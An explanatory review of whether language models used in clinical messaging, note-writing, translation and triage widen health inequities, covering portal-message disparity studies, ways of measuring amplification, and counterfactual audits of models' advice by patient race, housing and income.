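# Language models in clinical communication: do they widen health inequities, and which safeguards are proposed?

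## What do language models do in clinical communication, and what inequities are already there?

Clinical communication is the exchange of information between patients and the people who care for them, in messages, visits, notes, instructions and translations. Since about 2023, hospitals and clinics have used language models for parts of this work. These are systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Models now draft answers to patients' messages, write up visits, reword test results and help sort incoming mail. Many patients also ask chatbots health questions directly.

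Some groups of patients already wait longer for answers than others, or hear from a doctor less often. Using language models in this communication could widen these gaps, or narrow them, for instance by answering a patient in Spanish at a clinic where nobody speaks it. Judging either claim requires knowing what the models do and how large the gaps were without them.

### How a language model produces text

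A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Training sets the numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities, first using a huge collection of writing and then using examples of good answers and ratings of answers.

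A language model usually chooses each token partly by chance. Suppose that after the words "Your potassium is" a model gives "slightly" a probability of 60% and "normal" a probability of 10%. Most runs will continue with "slightly" and a few with "normal". Each token affects the probabilities for the next, so two replies that differ at the fourth word may end in different advice. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, checked real medication lists for dangerous combinations. Its output varied when the researchers repeated an identical query. A single pair of differing answers, one for a Black patient and one for a White patient, is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment.

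The text given to the model, called the prompt, usually holds much more than the patient's question. For example, *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) lists the standing instructions written by staff at Emory Healthcare, a health system in Georgia. The model must write as an experienced provider in the relevant department who knows the patient well, sound empathetic, and leave three asterisks wherever the clinician must fill something in. Software then adds details from the patient's record, such as their name, allergies and appointments.

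Small edits to these instructions change what patients read. After Emory moved to a newer model in April 2026, drafts began to include advice on what to do if symptoms got worse. Staff added an instruction to leave out precautionary emergency advice unless the prompt explicitly called for it. Anything in the prompt, including a name, a dialect or a spelling mistake, can change what the model is likely to write.

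### What the tools are used for

Adoption has been quick. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 31.5% of US general hospitals had a language model built into their record system in mid-2024, and another 24.7% planned to have one within a year. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 72% of physicians said they had brought at least one AI tool into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey covered AI in general, so its figures include some tools that are not language models.

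Language models draft replies to help care teams handle a growing number of patient messages. US patients send these messages through a patient portal, which is a secure website or app. Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reports a 153% rise in patient-written messages between 2020 and 2025. Emory receives about 8,000 requests for medical advice a day. The model drafts an answer to a request, and a nurse or doctor edits, sends or discards it. In the AMA survey, 19% of physicians used drafts like these, up from 9% two years earlier.

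A market-research survey of 120 US health systems, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026), put the figure at 36%. The two numbers are compatible because a health system can count as a user when only some of its doctors are. Clinicians who have the tool also don't necessarily rely on it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots made little use of the drafts, and nearly every draft needed editing before it was sent.

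Message sorting is less visible to patients and may be more consequential. It is part of triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and from whom. At Emory, a model labels each advice request by type, and in ten specialties software then sends administrative requests straight to administrative staff. A second model sets a priority for urgency, which Emory applies to about 3% of messages. Duke Health's innovation institute, DIHI, reported in February 2026 that triage nurses at Duke's endocrine clinic see a predicted category before they open a message. Figures on how widely sorting is used come from individual health systems like these two.

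Emory credits drafting and routing with cutting the average time a message stayed open from 6.55 days in December 2023 to 2.54 in December 2025. During that period, Emory also centralised its primary care messages and enforced new rules for prescription renewals. The average had already dropped to 3.13 days by December 2024, before automatic routing began. Over the following year, the share of messages completed within 24 hours fell from about 88% to 80%, while volume grew by a quarter. The tools may well have helped, but these figures do not separate their effect from that of Emory's other changes.

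The most widespread of these tools in hospitals is probably the ambient scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of the US hospitals that run on Epic, the country's largest medical-record system, had adopted a scribe by June 2025. This is a broad count that includes every hospital whose parent system had installed or was installing a scribe, whether or not the doctors in that hospital used it. In the AMA survey, 28% of physicians used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes.

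Use looks lower outside the US. A quarter of the 1,005 British general practitioners surveyed in *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* used generative AI at work, and about a third of that quarter used it for documentation after appointments.

Models also put medical text into plain language. When a clinician at Memorial Hermann, a hospital group in Houston, opens a laboratory or imaging result, Epic's assistant drafts a note explaining it to the patient. By September 2026 the tool had helped write over 55,000 such messages, according to Memorial Hermann (2026). The hospital also reports that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up questions when the clinician had started from a draft, but clinicians chose when to use the drafts and may have done so for simpler results. The nearest national figure comes from the AMA survey, in which 30% of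 physicians used AI for a broader category of writing that included discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes.

In 2026, 18% of the AMA's respondents used an AI service for translation, up from 14% in 2024. Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami, for example, introduced a Spanish-language version of Epic's drafting tool. According to *Not 'built in a vacuum'* in Becker's Hospital Review, the tool analyses a patient's message and suggests a reply, which the provider reviews and edits before sending. A provider who doesn't read Spanish could do little to review or edit that reply.

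Health systems provide some of the chatbots that patients consult themselves. Vanderbilt Health, in Tennessee, has added an assistant to its portal. It runs on an OpenAI model and receives Vanderbilt's triage protocols along with each patient's question. The other chatbots are general products such as ChatGPT, which patients use with no clinician involved. Doctors can only guess how common that is. In the AMA survey, 30% of doctors believed that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them they were.

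### Unequal care without the tools

A disparity is a measured difference in health or care between groups, and a health inequity is a disparity that is avoidable and unfair. Older patients see doctors more often than younger ones, but people don't generally consider this unfair because older patients are ill more often. If two people write to the same clinic about the same symptom and only one hears from the doctor, the difference may be unfair and needs explaining. Statistics can establish a disparity, but calling it an inequity also requires an argument about its causes and what the clinic could have done differently.

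The largest recent study of portal messages is *Care Team Response to Patient Portal Message Content and Writing Style*, published in JAMA Network Open in August 2026 by Mitchell Tang, a health-policy researcher at Columbia University, and colleagues. It covers 3,619,390 message threads that 511,020 adults sent to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, from 2021 to 2023.

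Most of these messages went to a shared inbox rather than to the person the patient had addressed. A nurse or medical assistant read them and either answered or passed them on. Someone on the care team replied to 77.5% of threads, but the intended clinician replied to only 32.0%, according to Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees* (2026). Staff in the shared inbox therefore largely determined which patients' problems reached a doctor.

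Black patients were 3.7 percentage points less likely than White patients to get a reply from the clinician they had written to, a relative drop of 11.6%. The gap was only 1.1 points for a reply from anyone. Both figures account for the patients' health and earlier use of care, the time of sending, and the practice and clinician they wrote to. The adjustment for practice and clinician means that the gap does not simply come from Black patients writing to busier doctors. Patterns were similar for Hispanic patients, patients who preferred a language other than English, those whose education ended with high school, and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

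Tang and colleagues then used a statistical decomposition to estimate how much of each group's gap was associated with differences in message content and how much with differences in writing style. The analysis used a random subsample of about 990,000 English-language threads. Software sorted each message by content into one of 20 topics and separately coded its style by length, reading level, sentiment, question and exclamation marks, polite wording, and the way it opened.

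| Patients | Compared with | Share of the gap explained by writing style | Share explained by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 48.0% | 5.7% |
| Hispanic | White | 34.9% | less than zero |
| High school education | College degree | 60.5% | 12.7% |
| Medicaid | Commercial insurance | 42.8% | 10.1% |

The negative entry means that Hispanic patients tended to write about topics that clinicians answer themselves, so their gap would have been wider if everyone had written about the same topics. For Black patients, style accounts for about 1.8 of the 3.7 points. Style and content together leave nearly half of their gap unexplained, and the study does not identify the source of the remainder.

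Some of the style effects are large. Clinicians answered 38.7% of messages that opened with their last name, compared with 25.7% of messages with no greeting. Threads of 200 words or more reached the intended clinician 49.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% for those of 25 words or fewer. Patients from the disadvantaged groups more often sent short messages without question marks or exclamation marks. Courtesy did not reliably help. Messages containing "please" did worse than messages without it (26.8% against 33.8%), perhaps because people say "please" when they ask for a refill. Published accounts disagree about reading level. Medical Economics describes a peak at sixth- to ninth-grade level, while epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026) reports no effect.

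The data are consistent with staff rewarding people who write like professionals, but they don't prove it. The study is cross-sectional, meaning that it observed messages as patients sent them, and nobody rewrote a message to see whether the response changed. Length is especially hard to interpret because a person with a complicated problem needs more words to describe it, and the 20 topic labels are too coarse to tell a mild headache from an alarming one. Some of what the analysis counts as style may therefore reflect how serious the problem is. Tang and colleagues accept that style could be a proxy for something they did not measure, but they think this less likely because the pattern held across topics and groups of patients.

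The study's data were also limited. All the messages came from one academic health system, and White patients sent 83.0% of the threads and Black patients 3.7%, according to HealthDay (2026). The researchers left out the 1% of messages in languages other than English, so the patients with the least English are missing. The data also omit replies by telephone or in person.

A nurse's answer is not necessarily worse than a doctor's. Doctors answered only 19.6% of refill requests, which is how triage should work. The study measured whether anyone replied and whether the intended clinician did, but it did not measure patients' health. Even so, a system that passes on equally urgent messages at different rates depending on their greeting is avoidably unfair, and if that happened in Massachusetts, it was an inequity.

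An earlier study, *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages by Patient Race*, found much the same division of labour in 57,704 messages that about 40,000 patients sent to Boston Medical Center between January and November 2021. According to Becker's Hospital Review's summary, patients from racial and ethnic minorities were as likely as White patients to get a reply, but their replies came less often from an attending physician and more often from a registered nurse. A clinic that tracked only reply rates would have missed this disparity.

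Tang and colleagues suggest that a model in inbox software could extract the clinical content of a message and show it to staff without the writer's style. They also warn that a model trained on past decisions could repeat the same bias. Artsi and colleagues note that minor changes in phrasing can also alter a model's output.

Reply times differ more by patients' preferred language than by race. *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* examined messages from nearly 342,000 patients to their primary care teams. According to TechTarget's *In patient portal surge, Black patients wait longer for responses*, 68.4% of messages from patients who preferred English got an answer within a day, compared with 58% from those who preferred another language. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was 4.1 points. The adjusted gap was 1.1 points each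 for Black and Hispanic patients, and 4.9 points for people covered by both Medicare and Medicaid compared with the commercially insured.

The researchers trace much of this to the clinics. Those serving more patients with limited English proficiency (the US term for being unable to manage one's care in English) were less likely to have the staff or procedures to meet language needs promptly. TechTarget adds that such clinics may lack the money for bilingual staff, medical interpreters or translation technology. This evidence covers written messages, not how often patients get an interpreter at a visit. It does show that the realistic alternative to machine translation is sometimes a long wait. Human interpreters also make errors.

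Patients can also be treated unequally in their medical records. Stigmatising language is wording that doubts, blames or belittles the patient, such as writing that someone "claims" to be in pain. US patients now have a legal right to read their notes online, and some feel judged by what they read, according to *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* (Vanka, 2025). The study held focus groups with 27 patients, doctors and medical educators, who agreed on ten guidelines for more considerate notes. Focus groups can show that the problem exists, but not whether notes about Black patients, for example, contain more of this wording than notes about White patients.

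Such phrases spread further when software reuses them. A model that summarises a chart works from old notes, so a doubt one doctor typed years ago can appear in the summary the next doctor reads before the visit.

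## What would count as amplifying an inequity?

A new tool can reproduce, widen or narrow a clinic's existing gap in care, or move it to another group. Suppose inbox software shows staff the clinical content of each English message without the writer's style. Patients who write short, blunt messages might then reach a doctor as often as anyone else. But if the software skips messages in Spanish, the patients who sent them could fall further behind. Evaluators who checked only English messages would miss this and conclude that the software had worked.

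Amplification means widening. It is the difference between two gaps:

amplification = (gap with the tool) − (gap without the tool)

A positive result means the tool widened the gap, zero means it reproduced the gap, and a negative result means it narrowed the gap. Each subtraction compares one pair of groups, so finding a gap that has changed requires repeating the subtraction for several pairs.

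Both gaps have to be measured across all patients, whether or not they use the tool. A chatbot that answers everyone equally well would still widen a gap if mostly well-off patients used it. Public health researchers call this intervention-generated inequality. Veinot and colleagues trace it to differences in access, uptake, adherence and effectiveness, in a model that appears in the review *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion*.

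### Why compare with actual care?

Almost any real tool would fail a comparison with perfect care, which would have no unfair gaps. Even a tool that halved an existing gap would fail, and rejecting it would leave patients with the larger gap. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) makes the general point that an algorithm that violates a measure of fairness does not necessarily make final outcomes worse than they were without it.

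*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, rightly compared three sets of decisions about which families to investigate: those staff made alone, those staff made with an algorithm's advice, and those the algorithm would have made alone. Staff with the algorithm made more equitable decisions than staff alone. The algorithm alone would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than staff alone did. The same software could therefore narrow or widen a gap, depending on who made the final decision.

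Amplification is measured against the care patients actually receive, so a tool that exactly reproduces an unfair gap in that care has an amplification of zero, even though the inequity remains.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The subtraction also depends on how we measure the gap. The numbers below are invented, but the starting rates resemble those in the Massachusetts portal study. Before a clinic adopts a tool, doctors answer 32% of messages from group A and 28.3% from group B. With the tool, both rates rise by a quarter. The last two rows show other ways the rates might have risen.

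| Invented scenario | Group A | Group B | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio of replies, A to B | Ratio of non-replies, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 32.0% | 28.3% | 3.7 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Both rates rise by a quarter | 40.0% | 35.4% | 4.6 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| Both rates rise by 8 points | 40.0% | 36.3% | 3.7 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| A rises by 8 points, B by 7.5 | 40.0% | 35.8% | 4.2 | 1.12 | 1.07 |

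When both groups' reply rates rise by a quarter, the ratio between them stays the same, so the tool reproduces the relative gap. But it amplifies the absolute gap, which grows by 0.9 percentage points. For every 1,000 messages from each group, group B used to get 37 fewer replies than group A and now gets 46 fewer.

The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in the last row. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, showed that this can happen when the rates in both groups rise or both fall. The size of a relative gap also depends on whether one counts the people who have the outcome or the people who lack it, as *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* describes for disease. In the table, when both groups' reply rates rise by 8 points, the relative gap in replies shrinks and the relative gap in non-replies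 grows.

The absolute gap better shows how many patients a problem affects, and so whether it deserves staff time. A ratio is more useful for rare events. If a model misses 2 emergencies per 10,000 messages in one group and 1 in another, the absolute gap is tiny, but the first group's risk is double. Reviews typically recommend reporting both measures, according to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*. Clinics should also publish the underlying rates, because a gap can close when doctors answer fewer of group A's messages.

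### From a model's output to a patient's health

A biased draft can harm people only once someone acts on it. A difference can appear at any of four steps, and each step needs a different kind of study.

| Step | Example of a difference | Study design that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | One patient's draft leaves out the advice to come in today | Counterfactual audit: researchers give a model the same case many times and change only one feature of the patient |
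| The clinician's action | A nurse corrects one draft and sends another unchanged | Experiment in which clinicians handle test cases with and without the model, or a study of their edits in real use |
| The care given | One patient gets an appointment this week, another next month | Comparison of care by group, ideally between clinics that a trial assigns at random to use the tool or not |
| The patient's health | One patient recovers, another ends up in hospital | Randomised trial that follows patients' health and is large enough to compare groups |

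A difference in a model's output can shrink or grow before it affects care. In an online experiment by Green and Chen (2019), described in *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness*, participants were more likely to adjust an algorithm's risk scores upwards when the defendant was Black, so even scores that met a fairness standard could have led to unfair decisions. Conversely, careful nurses might correct every unequal draft. An audit of a model's output therefore cannot establish that the model amplifies an inequity in care, though it can reveal a problem worth investigating.

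It is also uncertain whether a change in care will affect a patient's health. Ranji explains in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that research on the quality of care traditionally separates structures, processes and outcomes. A doctor's reply is part of the process, and a faster reply may or may not improve the patient's health.

The formula requires the gap that would have existed without the tool over the same period, which nobody can observe directly in studies of real use. A before-and-after study uses the earlier gap instead, so the effects of new staff or new rules can look like effects of the tool. Comparison with similar clinics that don't use the tool gives a better estimate, and random assignment gives the best one.

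In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of ambient scribes in real practice. All had before-and-after or single-group designs, and none reported results by language and demographic group. Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations, and health systems may hold unpublished analyses. The missing breakdown matters because clinicians later rely on the notes for handovers and treatment decisions, so an error can affect care long after the visit.

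### Is one model worse than many biased clinicians?

Clinicians are biased too, so a model with the same average bias might seem to change nothing. Critics of "algorithmic monoculture", the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a kind, disagree. Applied to medicine, their argument runs as follows:

1. Clinicians have different biases, so a patient whom one doctor doubts may get a fair hearing from the next.
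2. A model used in every clinic has the same bias in every clinic.
3. The same patients therefore get worse care wherever they go, and a second opinion no longer protects them.
4. Harm that falls repeatedly on the same people is worse than an equal amount of harm spread across many.
5. One shared model is therefore worse than many differently biased clinicians, even if it makes no more mistakes on average.

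A hypothetical example shows how much sharing a model could matter. Suppose every clinic wrongly treats 10% of urgent messages as routine. If the clinics' mistakes are unrelated, a patient who sends an urgent message to two of them has a 1% chance that both will treat it as routine. If both use a model that always makes the same mistake on the same message, the chance is 10%.

Clinicians' biases partly overlap. In the Massachusetts data, the gap in replies to Black patients remained after adjustment for practice and clinician. If many doctors share a bias, seeing a different doctor protects patients less, and a shared model replaces biases that were already fairly uniform.

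A shared model may also behave less uniformly than the argument assumes. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared components cause the same people to get bad results from every decision-maker. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, usually more strongly for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed when the shared component was a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks), and they depended significantly on how developers adapted it. Health systems write their own instructions for drafting tools, and a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second run, so its mistakes need not repeat everywhere.

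Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the claim that monoculture, where decision-makers share an algorithm, shuts more people out. In hiring, their main example, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. Whether a whole group is excluded depends on the algorithms available. If each ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is excluded. If none does, sharing one guarantees that no group is excluded, while using a mixture could still exclude a group.

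The point about fixed numbers applies to a care programme with 100 places. It applies less well to triage, because a model can label any number of urgent messages as routine. A blind spot shared by every clinic could leave more patients without timely help from anyone.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and eliminate, because its results come from one ranking. This seems to be the better reply in medicine. An auditor can give a model the same message a thousand times under different names, which no one could do with a thousand nurses, and one correction can reach every clinic. But this only helps if someone has access to the model, looks for the problem and fixes it.

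### The 2019 study of cost and need

The best-known inspection of this kind was of older prediction software, not a language model. US health systems used the software to find patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) used health records and an algorithm's risk scores and inputs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone at or above the 97th percentile of risk. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

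The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, how the health system treats Black patients, and how much Black patients trust it. The algorithm scored lower spending as lower need. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

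Doctors had a chance to correct the error, because they could also consider patients with scores from the 55th percentile up. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. The doctors' review therefore left most of the bias in the scores uncorrected.

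The manufacturer, which PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies as Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed what the algorithm predicted from cost alone to a combination of cost and health, keeping the same data and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues said the goal was to include such improvements in a future version, but did not report that this had happened.

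The study did not measure amplification in the strict sense, because it compared the algorithm with better ways of choosing patients rather than with enrolment before hospitals had an algorithm. It does support the claim that a fault in centrally supplied software can be corrected centrally. But the correction depended heavily on access to the software's inputs and objectives, which outside researchers rarely get for commercial products.

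A model that sorts patients' messages could repeat the mistake if developers train it on which messages reached a doctor in the past, because access to a doctor is not the same as need for one. A better training target can also help explain part of an existing disparity. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* describes how Pierson and colleagues trained a model to read knee X-rays using the pain that patients reported instead of radiologists' assessments of arthritis. The model's scores accounted for about 43% of the racial gap in reported pain, compared with about 9% for the standard grading of X-rays.

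### When model-written notes become training data

A gap might also grow from one generation of models to the next. Developers train medical models on clinical records, and models now write part of those records. *The new narrative medicine* notes that DAX Copilot, a commercial scribe, was trained on more than 10 million encounters. A model tends to favour common wording and findings. If its notes leave out some of the unusual ones, these will appear too rarely in the next model's training data, and that model may leave out more. Patients whose illnesses look different from the majority's would be most at risk.

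In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this loop. They trained a language model on real radiology reports and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on that output, and repeated the process. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample.

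In a separate experiment with image generators, the share of chest X-ray images that appeared male rose from 53% to 70%, a direct sign of one group displacing another. For written notes, it is still an inference that lost findings lead to wider gaps between patients.

Training only on a model's own output is also the worst case. Mixing in real reports slowed the decline, and hospital records will contain both real and generated reports for years. Clinicians are supposed to correct drafts before signing them, although they may not notice omissions.

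Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, acknowledges that the effect on patients is still theoretical. Shih proposes that record software mark every entry written with AI, so developers can filter these entries out, and that hospitals keep separate archives of notes written by people. Those archives would also need checking, because the notes would preserve the prejudices of the clinicians who wrote them.

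## Do models give different advice when only the patient's identity changes?

Models sometimes do give different advice, but recent audits don't show a general disadvantage for patients of one race or sex. In several tests, mentioning homelessness, psychiatric illness or frequent emergency visits changed the advice more than mentioning race did. Even these effects vary from model to model, and some studies found them in opposite directions.

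The evidence comes mostly from counterfactual audits, which change one feature of the patient and keep the rest of the case the same. These audits are simple to run, but their results are easy to misinterpret because a model's answers also vary by chance.

### How a counterfactual audit works

An audit of a triage model might go like this:

1. Researchers write or collect short case descriptions. One might describe a 45-year-old with chest pain and give the symptoms, pulse and blood pressure.
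2. They make copies of each case that differ only in an identity cue, which is whatever tells the model who the patient is. One copy might say "a White man" and the other "a Black man", or one might call the patient Greg and the other Jamal.
3. They give every copy to the model with the same instructions and ask for an answer that software can count, such as "urgent" or "not urgent".
4. They compare the answers within each case.

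Changing only the patient's identity in a prompt gives a cleaner comparison than real hospital data, where groups of patients also differ in their illnesses, but the rest of the prompt has to match exactly. In a four-case pilot reported in *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a model's caution about controlled drugs changed in three cases when the patient was changed to a Black woman on Medicaid. This apparent bias can't be attributed to identity alone, because the team found that the prescribing prompt for the reference patient contained extra wording.

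A different answer may also be medically correct. A doctor should consider pregnancy in a young woman with abdominal pain, but not in a man. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore listed in advance the differences a clinician could defend.

### Flip rate and noise floor

The flip rate is the share of answers that change when researchers change the identity cue. The noise floor is the share that change when they rerun the identical prompt.

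Suppose a model gives different answers to the White and Black versions of 100 cases out of 1,000, a flip rate of 10%. If 9% of answers also change when the same prompt is run again, the 10% is very weak evidence of bias, because about 90 of the 100 changes would be expected anyway and chance alone would produce 100 or more in roughly one audit out of seven.

It is also very weak evidence of fairness. For a yes-or-no answer to a given case, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

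expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

The last term is the square of the change in the chance of a "yes" that the identity cue causes. Squaring makes a small number much smaller, so a small but real difference barely raises the flip rate.

For example, suppose a model marks the White version of every case urgent 10% of the time and never marks the Black version urgent. Two runs of the White version disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and two runs of the Black version never disagree, so the average noise floor is 9%. Adding the squared difference between the urgent rates (0.1², or 1 percentage point) gives a flip rate of 10%, as in the audit above. An auditor who re-ran only the White version would compare that 10% with a noise floor of 18% and might pass the model despite the disparity.

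The direction of the changes reveals the problem. Noise should push about as many answers towards "urgent" as away from it, so 100 random changes would split roughly 50 to 50. In the imagined model, all 100 go against the Black patient. Auditors should therefore count the changes in each direction and test whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce. This test can still miss effects that cancel out, for example if a model favours one group in cases of chest pain and another in cases of headache.

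A model's decisions can often differ between runs even when nothing about the patient changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a service labelled as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the team had supplied no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its rate. The figures for single decisions are rough because the study used only 16 cases.

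Researchers can reduce the noise by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most probable token. In the same study, this removed all disagreement in three of the four models that the team ran on its own computer, but not in a model hosted by an outside company. However, if a model is almost evenly split between two answers, a slight effect from an identity cue can reverse its answer on every run at temperature zero. If a hospital's tool normally picks tokens partly by chance, an audit at temperature zero also tests the model under different settings from those used with patients.

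### How training text could produce a difference

Much of the medical text that models learn from comes from health systems that already treat groups of patients differently. If notes about homeless patients often go on to discuss mental illness, training makes psychiatric terms more probable after the word "homeless". When that word appears in a prompt about a cut hand, this association can make the model more likely to suggest a psychiatric assessment.

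False beliefs can enter the same way. In an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues (2016), half of the White medical students and trainee doctors endorsed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower than a White patient's.

Doctors should know that some diseases are more common in certain groups, as sickle cell disease is among people of African descent. A model errs when it exaggerates such a pattern or applies it where it is irrelevant. Zack and colleagues (2024) found these errors in GPT-4, which wrote stereotyped patient descriptions and did not reflect how conditions are distributed across groups. Their study is now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced GPT-4 several times.

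Later stages of training can have the opposite effect, because developers use people's ratings to teach models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race. An explicit racial label might trigger this care when a name would not, which is a good reason to test both.

### Audits that found different advice

The best-known evidence comes from a team at Mount Sinai in New York and its collaborators. In the study as published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, they gave nine models 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding medically unsupported differences by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity.

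An earlier version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), describes the method on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 emergency cases, and two doctors checked 200 of them. Each case came in a neutral version and in 23 versions that gave the patient an identity, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". Nine models then gave a total of 432,000 answers to four questions about each version: how urgent the case was, what tests to order, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

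Advice on mental health differed by far the most, and it differed in all nine models. GPT-4o, for instance, was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for an unhoused patient than for the same patient with no identity given. The effects on urgency were small. With all models combined, urgency scores for Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients rose by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

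Many of the differences were towards more care. Models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients than for the neutral patient. A higher urgency rating could mean a shorter wait, but an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and a psychiatric assessment prompted by someone's sexuality reflects a stereotype. The income results were more familiar, with models more often suggesting advanced scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income ones.

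Random variation is unlikely to explain these results, because the team compared averages over hundreds of cases, and random changes mostly cancel out in an average. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that, for the published version, the team also ran 100 cases five times on each model and found no significant difference between the runs.

The number of tests is more of a concern. With 23 identities, four questions and nine models, the earlier version allowed 828 comparisons. A result counted as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, so about 41 of the 828 could pass even if identity never mattered. The description of the statistical methods includes no correction for this. The small urgency effects, which had a p-value of 0.02, might therefore be due to chance, but the mental health effects are much too large and widespread to be explained that way.

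In 2026, two of the same researchers took part in a narrower audit, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*. Tessler, Omar and colleagues gave 12 models 100 invented cases of dizziness, each in a neutral version and 33 versions that stated the patient's identity. Each model answered five yes-or-no questions about every version ten times, for a total of 2.04 million answers.

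Mental health again showed the largest differences, but here they were in the opposite direction. Compared with the neutral patient, models recommended a referral 12.2 percentage points less often for Black transgender women and 7.7 points less often for homeless patients. They recommended brain imaging 4.0 points more often for low-income patients. The gaps shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. This makes sense, because other details in the prompt can influence the answer more when the symptoms leave it unclear.

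### No detected disadvantage in pain treatment

Pain treatment is a good place to look for racial bias, because doctors have no objective test for pain and many studies have found that they undertreat it in minority patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each of which was one model at one setting, for example with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

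The audit used 50 pain cases that a clinical expert wrote for an existing test called Q-Pain, and six that Young and Matthews drafted with Claude. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. One set of prompts gave the patient's race and gender in a label, and another used a name that implied them. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment. The researchers compared the answers for each patient with those for a White man with the same case.

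An early trial failed because the cases included the patient's own pain rating, which the models copied in 61% to 100% of their answers. Such a test would have found no bias because the models were not assessing the pain themselves. Young and Matthews removed the ratings and described behaviour instead, such as pacing or guarding a leg.

The main tests included 1,386 comparisons, of which 25 had a p-value below 0.05. If identity made no difference, up to about 69 would fall below that threshold by chance on average, so 25 is no sign of bias. None of the 25 remained significant after a correction designed to limit the share of false positives among significant results.

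Six differences did remain significant under a less strict correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10.3 points more often than to White men. All six appeared when race was stated explicitly rather than implied by a name. Young and Matthews suggest that models may have learned to respond with care to stated race, but did not test this.

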